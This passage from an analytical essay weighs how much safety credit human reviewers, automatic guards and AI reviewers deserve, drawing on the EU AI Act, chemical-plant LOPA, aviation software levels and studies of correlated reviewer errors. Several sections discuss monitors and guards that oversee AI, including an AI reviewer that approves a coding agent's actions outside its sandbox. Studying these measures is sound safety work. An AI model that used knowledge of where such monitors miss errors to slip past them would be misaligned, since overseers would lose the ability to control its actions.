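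The developer's ordinary records can make the estimate worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about review capacity, points out that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose again that 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. If the share that reviewers notice falls from 90% to 45%, the number of reported errors falls from 90 to 45. The developer could conclude that the model now makes half as many errors, even though its error rate hasn't changed.

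Many AI developers also don't employ the reviewers whose performance they are estimating. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to 500 hospitals decides what appears on the screen, but each hospital decides how many doctors are on duty and how many scans each one reads.

Independent assessment is the usual remedy for this kind of conflict, and the car standard already requires it for the hazard analysis. But an assessor without data on reviewers can check only whether the developer's reasoning sounds plausible. A starting credit of zero gives the developer a reason to collect that data. The developer could still plant easy errors in the test, so the no-credit view also requires independent assessors.

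### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to take a position on human oversight. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

In the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to:

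- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

When AI identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, an additional rule requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work.

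Article 14 does not set a detection rate or a test that overseers must pass. Article 9 does require providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with requirements that include Article 14's, so a regulator could ask for a trial of the oversight. But Article 9 lets providers choose the appropriate measures and thresholds, so the incentive problem remains.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find it odd that the Act names automation bias but no other cognitive bias. They also argue that it assigns responsibility badly, because the provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but some of the causes lie in the workplace, which the organization using the AI controls. Awareness may not be enough anyway. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

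However, Article 14 does not work like a controllability credit, because a high-risk system must meet the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy, no matter how good its overseers are. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain after those requirements are met.

Something closer to a credit appears earlier, in the rules that decide which systems are high-risk at all. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system for one of the Annex III uses escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

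| What the AI is intended to do | Where the human judgment comes in |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Not specified |
| Improve the result of something a person has already done | Before the AI |
| Detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Before the AI, and again afterwards if the assessment might change |
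| Prepare for an assessment | Usually after the AI |

A system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider decides whether its own product is high-risk, documents its reasoning and gives the documentation to the authorities if they ask. The provider does not have to show that anybody would notice the AI's mistakes.

The exemption is easy to defend when the AI's role is minor. A tool that corrects the grammar of a finished report can do little harm even if nobody checks it. The exemption is harder to defend for preparatory work, such as the translation of initial documents, which the Act's preamble gives as an example. If an official who assesses a foreign applicant can't read the original language, they can't tell a mistranslated date from a correct one, and they will base their decision on the error. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on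 how to classify such systems, but Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* notes that even the final version will not be binding by itself.

Neither article therefore requires direct proof that human oversight works, and regulators won't be able to enforce either for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review reports that the date for Annex III uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery now apply from August 2, 2028. Until then, nobody will know how much evidence a regulator or court would expect to satisfy the word "effectively".

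### Whether companies can earn the credit

Critics of the no-credit view reply that poor oversight often results from poor design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) starts from four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognize a problem, be in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. A company can work on all of these, for instance by giving reviewers the authority to stop a process or by shortening their shifts.

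Faas and colleagues held workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they could concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade wrongly. The researchers used these sessions and theories of work design to draw up twelve considerations for people who build review software. These considerations are sensible starting points, but a company would still have to count the errors its reviewers catch to find out whether following them helps.

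Green also expects some improvement from better design. One promising method is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer. This gives them something to compare the answer with, but it uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Hiring more reviewers works better where the caseload is fixed than where it can keep growing. In Naito's model, reviewers are overloaded when the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs exceeds their total working time. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito excludes cases such as a hospital whose staff use AI on a fixed caseload, where training and hiring may well keep up. Patent offices and courts are more vulnerable to overload because anyone with an AI can send them more documents.

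The most practical objection is that giving oversight no credit discourages companies from improving it. If a hospital with two careful readers for every scan faces the same requirements as one where a tired doctor clicks "approve", the second reader adds expense without easing the requirements. This would be a serious flaw if credit were withheld permanently, but the sceptics would withhold it only until somebody tests the reviewers.

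Showing that reviewers catch and correct errors could greatly reduce the testing a developer has to do. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, reviewers who corrected 90% of errors reduced the number of error-free tests needed from 2,995 to 299. If reviewers caught and corrected all 29 planted errors in a trial, the result would support the 90% figure with 95% confidence, provided the planted errors resembled real ones. Planting 29 errors will often be cheaper than running 2,696 more tests, but the advantage shrinks if the developer has to repeat the exercise at every hospital and after every update. Bainbridge gives another reason to limit planted errors: operators stop trusting a system when someone artificially increases its failures to keep them alert.

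New products are the hardest case for the no-credit view because nobody has yet reviewed their output in daily work. Green's experiments could provide early evidence, but reviewers in a short trial are fresh and may guess that someone is watching them. Until better evidence arrives, giving oversight no credit would hold back some useful tools whose reviewers are excellent. That loss is hard to justify when the worst likely error is a clumsy sentence in a newsletter, but much easier to accept when an error could kill a patient.

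## The case for limiting the credit and setting minimum levels by severity

The limited-credit view limits how far human correction can reduce the required rigor. It also sets a minimum level of rigor based on the severity of possible harm, however good the reviewers are. The developer of a tool that suggests drug doses would need strong evidence about the tool itself, even if a pharmacist checked every dose.

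Both ideas are familiar outside AI. Chemical companies limit the safety credit they give to operators' responses to alarms, and aviation authorities set minimum assurance levels for software according to how bad a failure could be.

### How chemical companies count layers of protection

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way of estimating how often an accident will happen. Engineers start with how often something goes wrong and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it. They add up the results for all possible causes and compare the total with the highest frequency the company will accept.

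British regulators and fuel companies wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) after a gasoline tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot. Under these standards, a safeguard counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself, it is independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards, and the company can check that it still works. An alarm therefore counts only together with the operator's response and the equipment that carries out that response.

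The guidance assumes that an ordinary alarm layer fails at least one time in ten, so it can reduce risk by a factor of 10 at most. To claim that much, a company needs written instructions, regular practice, an operator who is always present, a clear high-priority alarm and enough time to respond. To claim more, it must design and assess the whole layer, including the operator, under the formal standard for safety instrumented systems. HSE and the engineering association EEMUA, in *Safety Related Alarm*, use the same threshold. The fuel storage guidance rules out claiming a factor of 100 for any function that relies on an operator, even with a formal assessment.

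In one of the guidance's examples, a worker does a task once a week and makes a particular error 1% of the time, so the error occurs 0.52 times a year (52 × 0.01). Suppose the error sends gasoline into a nearly full tank, and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years.

| Credit for the operator who answers the alarm | Overflows per year with no other safeguard | Reduction still needed from other layers |
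|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 5,200 times |
| Factor of 10 (the ceiling) | 0.052 | 520 times |
| Factor of 100 | 0.0052 | 52 times |

The operator makes the remaining task ten times easier, but automatic shut-offs and other safeguards still have to do most of the work.

If the worker who opened the wrong valve also answers the alarm, the response gets no credit. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains that whatever caused the first mistake, such as fatigue or faulty instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds. LOPA also forbids engineers from counting the same work group twice in one accident scenario. An AI developer who followed these rules could not multiply the success rates of two reviewers on the same team, because they may miss the same errors.

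### Where the ceiling comes from

The factor of 10 has some basis in research on human error. Bridges and colleagues cite a 1983 study of nuclear control rooms, which suggested that an operator has a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly with 10 minutes to think and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. By those figures, though, an operator with 40 minutes might deserve much more credit than a factor of 10.

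Some of the assumed failures come from equipment. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* includes example calculations in which ordinary alarm hardware fails 4.5% of the time. For the whole layer to work nine times in ten, the operator would have to respond correctly about 94% of the time. Someone who reads an AI's draft on a screen doesn't depend on a sensor or a valve, but they also have no alarm to warn them that something is wrong. The factor of 10 reflects neither difference, so AI developers have little reason to adopt that exact number.

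Bridges and colleagues also report 98 drills at three chemical companies, covering 12 different alarm responses. The operators responded correctly and in time in every drill, usually taking 2 to 7 minutes when they had between 10 and 30. Taken together, 98 successes support a failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, which would justify a factor of more than 30. The companies still received credit for a factor of only 10, which was reasonable because no single response had more than 12 drills. The drills also didn't test the first step, noticing the alarm, because a supervisor handed each operator a card that described it. Noticing is the step most in doubt when people review AI output.

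Company policy also affects how much credit alarms receive. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit while others allow a factor of 100. Operators' abilities are unlikely to differ that much between companies.

A better justification for a ceiling is that higher credit is hard to prove. If reviewers catch every planted error in a test, 29 errors are enough to support a 90% success rate, but 299 are needed to support 99%. A modest test can therefore establish a factor of roughly 10. On this reasoning, the ceiling should be higher for a company that runs a larger test.

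Chemical engineers already treat one limit on credit this way. A relief valve protects a tank from excess pressure only if workers have left the pipe to it open. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (2026), Bridges, Dowell and Massello report that studies at several companies found the pipe shut by mistake about 1% to 4% of the time. An industry committee therefore limited the credit for such valves to a factor of 10. A company can claim more if independent audits show that its workers leave the pipe shut less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs a more reliable way to keep the pipe open.

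A ceiling can also be too generous if companies treat it as the standard allowance. Bridges and colleagues say that most companies have no program for testing how people respond to critical alarms. The credit should also depend on working conditions. By Bridges and colleagues' formula, an operator who practices a response once a year fails about 2% of the time when all other conditions are good. Twelve-hour shifts multiply that by five, to about 11%, which is too high to earn any credit. Monthly practice would lower it to about 2.5%. A company that wants credit for its AI reviewers might have to limit their hours and give them regular practice on known errors.

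### How aviation sets levels by severity

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, has five levels. The failure rates below are Lohn's approximate figures. The wording on crew workload draws on a rule proposed in the Federal Register, accident investigators' account of Boeing's classes, and a definition from the training company Sassofia (2023).

| Level | Effect of a failure | Approximate failures per hour | Effect on crew workload |
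|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | – |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | So heavy that nobody can rely on the crew to work accurately or finish their tasks |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Increased |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Slightly increased |
| E | None | No specific target | – |

Controllability is not a separate factor, but engineers still consider what the crew can handle when they choose the severity class. If they expect pilots to deal with a failure easily, they may classify it as minor. They can therefore give human correction a large credit without recording it.

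This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a system called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize it and respond in time. In simulator tests with pilots, Boeing moved the part of the tail that MCAS controls but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could trigger the system, so the pilots never faced the other warnings the fault would cause.

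In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March after a similar fault, killing 157. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same problem, switched off the automatic movement and landed safely. Pilots could correct the failure, but less reliably than the rating assumed.

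If Boeing had rated MCAS by what could happen when nobody corrected it, it would presumably have classed a failure as catastrophic. In Lohn's figures, the target for a catastrophic failure is 10,000 times stricter than the target for a major one. In 2020 Congress called for clearer documentation of pilots' response times, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) includes this in its guidance to manufacturers. Better records make it easier to challenge the assumption that pilots will respond in time, but a minimum level based on severity is reliable only if the severity rating assumes no human correction.

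### A floor for AI

In November 2026, Srivastava proposed R-BED, a method for authorizing AI systems. It keeps safeguards out of the severity rating. Each way a system could cause harm is placed in one of four tiers, which determine how closely the company monitors the system after release. The assessor rates the consequence from class 1 (low) to class 4 (severe), then considers how many people or systems are exposed, how well tested the safeguards are, whether the evidence is current, and whether people would detect a failure before it did harm. The assessor then assigns the tier using the first rule that fits.

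| Rule | Situation | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class 3 or 4, with weak safeguards, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may be slower than the harm | 1 (strictest) |
| 2 | Class 4 or irreversible, with verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | 2, never lower |
| 3 | Class 3, with verified safeguards and current evidence | 2 |
| 4 | Class 2, with broad exposure and weak safeguards or evidence | 2 |
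| 5 | Any other class 2 case, or class 1 with broad exposure and weak safeguards | 3 |
| 6 | Anything else | 4 |

By default, a company retests its safeguards monthly in tier 1, quarterly in tier 2 and twice a year in tier 3. It must also renew the system's authorization at least every 90 days in tier 1, every 180 days in tier 2 and every 365 days in tier 3. Human review counts as a safeguard only after it has been tested with planted errors at a realistic workload. For severe harm, even the best safeguards can move a system only from tier 1 to tier 2.

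Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds and look up accounts. An unauthorized refund is a moderate harm (class 2), and the company can recover some of the money. If the agent serves many customers and nobody has tested the staff who approve its refunds, rule 4 puts this harm in tier 2. Once a test shows that the staff catch bad refunds, rule 5 moves the harm to tier 3 and halves the number of retests.

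The agent could also show one customer another customer's data. Srivastava rates this as moderate too, but irreversible, because the company can't make the customer forget what they read. With verified safeguards that act before the reply goes out, rule 2 keeps this failure in tier 2 permanently.

The rules have a gap when the safeguards against disclosure are weak. Rule 1 applies only to classes 3 and 4, so a moderate but irreversible harm can fall outside it. If few customers are exposed, the disclosure falls under rule 5 and is placed in tier 3, which requires less monitoring than a company with verified safeguards would need. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere Srivastava classifies every irreversible harm as "high-consequence". Treating irreversible harms as at least class 3 would close the gap by putting the weakly protected agent in tier 1.

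Srivastava describes the retest intervals as illustrative defaults and calls the benefit of the tiers an untested hypothesis. R-BED shows how a company could combine a limited credit with a minimum level, but there is no evidence yet that its tiers prevent more harm than spreading the same effort evenly.

### Whether a floor wastes effort

The limit on operators' credit comes from LOPA, but some of LOPA's inventors developed it partly to resist minimum levels of protection based on severity. Bridges and colleagues recall that in the 1990s, early standards would have required a minimum level of automatic protection for a given consequence, largely regardless of the safeguards a plant already had. They call such requirements arbitrary and say that many have since disappeared.

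Their objection is reasonable when people catch nearly every error. If pharmacists stop 999 in every 1,000 dangerous doses that an AI suggests, its developer would prevent more harm by working on a tool that people check less closely, as with the two hospital tools compared earlier.

Exaggerated severity ratings would add to the waste. Bridges and colleagues describe teams that assume a pipe will burst whenever it gets colder than its design allows, although this may happen in only one case in 50 or 100. People can imagine a disaster for almost any general-purpose AI product, so a minimum level based on the worst imaginable outcome would apply to nearly all of them.

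But the pharmacists' success rate is hard to establish. They would have to catch 2,995 planted errors without a miss to support it, and the result would hold only for similar errors under similar conditions. An average can also hide sudden failures. Srivastava points out that a burst of errors with a common cause can exhaust the people who respond to them. This might happen if an update made the dosing tool wrong about one drug in every hospital at once.

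The case for a minimum level is stronger when errors can't be undone, because an organization may discover that it has overrated its reviewers only after permanent harm. A company that has overrated its refund reviewers will see the losses in its accounts, recover some of the money and correct its estimate. A hospital may learn that it has overrated its pharmacists only when a patient dies. Lohn similarly contrasts self-driving cars, which companies can release in small numbers and learn from, with nuclear plants, where one complete failure could do too much damage for that approach to be as useful.

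The average number of errors that get through is also a poor guide when even one can't be undone. If reviewers have a 99% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance that they miss at least one in 100 is 63%. A company can repay a customer after a refund error. But when an error could mean a fatal dose, there is a strong reason to reduce the number of errors that reach reviewers, even if the reviewers are very good.

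The floor is therefore easier to defend for irreversible harms than for all severe ones. If a bank can reliably recall a large payment, and its reviewers have caught all 299 planted errors, the bank has a good case for more credit than a factor of 10. The same result for a dosing tool should reduce the testing its developer has to do, but the developer should still have to show that the tool rarely suggests a fatal dose.

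## The case for relying on automatic checks

A hospital that uses an AI to suggest doses can have a pharmacist review them and also program its ordering system to reject any dose above the maximum for that drug. People who favor automatic checks would base the safety argument on rules like this. A program that compares two numbers doesn't get tired or defer to the AI, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a pharmacist or a neural network.

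But a dose within the normal range can still be wrong for the patient, and the rule won't flag it. The value of automatic checks therefore depends on how many of the serious errors a simple program can recognize. To catch the rest, developers increasingly use a second AI to check the first, which is harder to justify.

### Moving the burden of proof to a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how engineers can use an AI component that they can't vouch for. The engineers surround it with simpler components, called guards or monitors, which check its actions while the system runs and override unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

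The guard then needs the rigorous evidence, which is much easier to gather for the guard than for the system it protects against. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, their best prediction is an even chance that it will run for another *n*. They know more about conventional software because they can study how it works. If they are already 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to have that confidence in it beforehand.

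A white paper from the University of York illustrates the idea with a drone flown by an AI. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The drone needs a steeper angle to stay up when it flies slower, and halving the speed roughly quadruples the angle. Suppose the drone needs an angle of 4 degrees at 40 meters per second and its wing stalls at 15 degrees. At 20 meters per second it would need 16 degrees, so it would stall. A monitor could prevent this by keeping the speed above 25 meters per second and the angle below 12 degrees, whatever the AI commands. The monitor's designers have to understand the wing, the sensors and the controls, but not the AI.

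A US test team used similar safeguards in July 2023, when AI agents trained in simulation flew a large uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A. According to slides published by MIT (2024), one limited the agents' commands and another disabled the agents if the aircraft exceeded set limits on speed or altitude.

Limits on speed and angle won't keep a drone from flying over a city, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a "geofence", a boundary in the air that a conventional navigation system can check and a conventional guidance system can enforce.

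Guards can also cause accidents, as Boeing's MCAS did when a false angle-of-attack reading led it to push the nose down. The evidence for a guard therefore has to cover its sensors and its interventions as well as its code.

### When the guard needs AI to see

A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other road users, and usually only AI can extract those from camera images. If the guard uses the same position data as the AI driver, it will approve a maneuver that hits someone missing from that data. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted where she was heading.

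Engineers could instead use a simple radar that triggers the brakes without any AI. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A simple system may also brake hard for a harmless object such as a cardboard box.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a series of defenses like those in a nuclear plant, where one system runs the plant efficiently, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, one AI would drive, a separate one would watch for danger and change lanes early, and a simple braking system would handle emergencies. The second AI wouldn't need strong evidence of safety because its job would be to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The braking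 system would need strong evidence, and braking can't prevent every kind of crash. The drone's stall monitor doesn't have this problem, because two measurements are enough to recognize the danger.

### Replacing the driver's reaction

A fully driverless car also has no driver whose reactions could justify a good controllability rating. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to compensate for this, as a supplement to the car standard. Three of the six authors work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics.

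*Transferability* is the car's ability to hand over safely from its main driving system to a backup, and to reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm. It has four classes:

| Class | What the backup can do |
|---|---|
| T0 | Takes over without any loss of function |
| T1 | Usually reaches a safe state in time, with minor limitations |
| T2 | Works only under some conditions, or may only be able to stop in its lane |
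| T3 | Does not exist, or often fails to reach a safe state in time |

Shinde and colleagues compare the class that a system's designers claim with the class that tests support in a particular setting. Suppose designers claim T1 for a truck because it can pull onto the shoulder after a fault. On a bridge without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The company would then have to qualify its claim, test further or keep the truck off such bridges. If the gap were two classes or more, the claim would be invalid for that setting.

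*Predictability* is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do before they must respond. A truck that brakes for no visible reason may surprise the driver behind it even when it is working as designed. This measure still relies on people, but they are outside the vehicle.

Under the proposal, engineers would need better evidence than the car standard requires for human drivers. They would deliberately cause faults, measure how often the backup succeeds, and base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval. They would also test predictability with human observers. But Shinde and colleagues do not set the pass marks, so a company could still choose convenient ones.

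### AI models as reviewers

No simple program can judge whether most AI-written text or code is right, so developers have begun to use AI models as reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses its Codex model, which also generates code, to review every change its programmers propose to internal code.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of proposed changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced AI review. People still decide whether to approve a change. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the AI missed.

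OpenAI also uses an AI reviewer to decide whether a coding agent may take an action outside its restricted environment. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of internal requests from March 2026. A reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%, so OpenAI tests safety separately, partly with invented dangerous requests because real ones are rare.

To measure how many errors an AI reviewer misses, researchers need code they know is faulty. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked AI models to write programs for security-sensitive tasks and used a mathematical solver to prove that some of the programs were vulnerable. One common fault occurs when a program reserves memory for a list of numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so a list of 1,073,741,825 numbers needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. That total is too large for a 32-bit calculation, so the result wraps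 around to 4. The program then reserves only 4 bytes and writes far beyond them.

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70, or 79%, with rates for each model ranging from 67% to 100%. Six conventional checking tools together had found only 2 of 90. A model can therefore notice a fault it failed to avoid when writing. But every program in the review test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also run a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in showing that other tools fall short. The models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

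Zietsman (2026) found that detection depends heavily on whether a reviewer can work out the intended rule from the code. Claude caught all five textbook programming mistakes in every run. Another five functions broke rules from fields such as insurance and tax, and Claude caught three of those bugs every time because the code contained clues to them. It never caught the bug in another of these functions, which estimated interest rates between two known points. The code ran normally and contained no clue that bond traders use a different formula.

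Zietsman then gave five more bugs to four AI reviewers, each of which reviewed every bug five times:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How household electricity is priced | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
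| How much reserve fuel an aircraft carries | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft, and Claude's reviews confidently presented the swapped figures as the official rule. Executable specifications, which are short tests that define the correct result for a given input, caught every bug in all three experiments. Zietsman had written them to target those bugs, so their perfect score shows only that a program can enforce a rule once somebody has written it down. There were so few bugs that the percentages are weak evidence about everyday code. Newer models may recall more of the published rules, but no model can infer a company's private rule that nobody has given it.

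AI reviewers also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that asking them to explain their verdicts and suggest corrections made this worse. False alarms waste programmers' time and can lead them to ignore correct warnings.

Results from real projects are less encouraging than Anthropic's. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, on GitHub. Projects accepted 45% of the 281 requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. On 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed requests that were closed without being accepted, most comments raised no important problem, judging by keywords. Poor AI reviews may not explain the gap in acceptance rates, since people may choose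 to review the changes they already want. The lower rate could even be a good sign if the rejected changes were bad.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

If one reviewer misses 10% of errors and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss only 1%. That is correct only if an error that gets past the first reviewer is no more likely than any other to get past the second. The general formula is:

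share both miss = share A misses × share of those that B also misses

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors and two reviewers each miss 100. If 80 of the errors break a rule that neither reviewer knows, both will miss all 80. Each also misses 20 of the other 920, and if those misses are independent, both will miss the same error less than once on average. Both reviewers therefore miss about 80 of the same errors, eight times the 10 expected from multiplying their miss rates. A third reviewer unaware of the rule would also miss those 80.

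In Zietsman's last experiment, Claude and Codex missed the same two of the five bugs, so using both was no better than using one. Each had a miss rate of 40%, so if their misses had been independent, both would have been expected to miss only 16% of bugs.

This mistake would affect how much testing a developer does. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, a developer who believed its checks caught 99% of errors would think it needed only 29 tests without an error. If the checks caught 92%, it would need 239.

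Shared mistakes are common in larger experiments too. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by 27 people often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and ran each on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

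The extra programs were still useful. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, across 224 programming problems, voting delivered about 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

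Using different models helps, but perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 43% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. Song's records are incomplete, so these figures are rough.

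Reviewers can also fail together because one trusts the other. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models code with a known vulnerability and notes from an analysis tool. When the notes falsely claimed that the code contained the missing safety check, some models detected the vulnerability up to 19 percentage points less often than with true notes. False alarms, which claimed that a check was missing when it was present, did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. Some models became more accurate because they looked for the check and found it. A separate request to verify each of the tool's claims recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was too small to be conclusive. People show a similar automation bias, so replacing them with AI doesn't necessarily remove it.

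Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two diverse systems. If each fails once in 10,000 uses, nobody can feasibly test whether both fail together only once in 100 million. Engineers may be able to show that a very simple guard probably contains no faults, which nobody can show for a second neural network. If they succeed, they don't have to estimate how often the guard and the AI fail together, because a guard without faults would not fail when the AI does.

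### Where a simple check is possible

A simple check is possible when someone can define what counts as safe and a program can measure it. In many tasks, this is true for some serious errors but not for others.

| Task | What a simple program can check | A serious error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone | Speed, angle of attack and position | Hitting a bird or another drone |
| Paying suppliers | Whether the amount matches the invoice | A forged invoice |
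| Suggesting drug doses | Whether the dose exceeds the maximum | The wrong drug at a normal dose |
| Writing code | Whether it passes the written tests | Breaking a rule that nobody wrote down |
| Summarizing contracts | Whether each quoted clause exists | Leaving out the clause that matters most |

An automatic check on supplier payments would stop an AI agent from paying 4,000 dollars on a 400-dollar invoice, even if a clerk approved the payment without reading it. The company could then reasonably ask for less evidence that the agent copies amounts correctly. It should not relax its requirements for spotting forged invoices, because the check doesn't detect them.

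Checking also works well when an AI produces a plan or design that conventional software can analyze. It doesn't matter how the AI arrived at a delivery schedule if a program can confirm that no truck is in two places at once. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the analysis tool may not work on an unusual design, such as a flight simulator that can't handle an asymmetrical airplane. For some tasks, such as inventing a strategy, no reliable tool exists.

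General-purpose AI agents are the hardest to check automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness in the office work these agents do is not easy to specify or check, and that the usual standard is "I know it when I see it". A customer can tell that a reply is rude or misses the point, but nobody can write a complete rule for this in advance. The company then has to rely on people, another AI or evidence about the agent itself.

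A company can sometimes change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on its own track, so that it no longer needs AI to recognize pedestrians and other traffic. A company could similarly let its payment agent pay only suppliers that staff have already verified, and only into the bank accounts on file. The agent would be less flexible, but criminals could no longer get paid by sending it most kinds of forged invoices.

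## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

When no simple program can recognize an error, a developer who wants a controllability credit has to rely on people to catch it. Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence of how often people do. The researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, often because they wrote those answers themselves, so they can count how many people correct.

The credit depends on the share of the AI's errors that people correct. To tell whether automation bias explains the errors they miss, researchers also need to know how people handle the same cases without AI, since a radiologist who overlooks a faint tumor might have overlooked it without AI too. Several of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

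### Doctors reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

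| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

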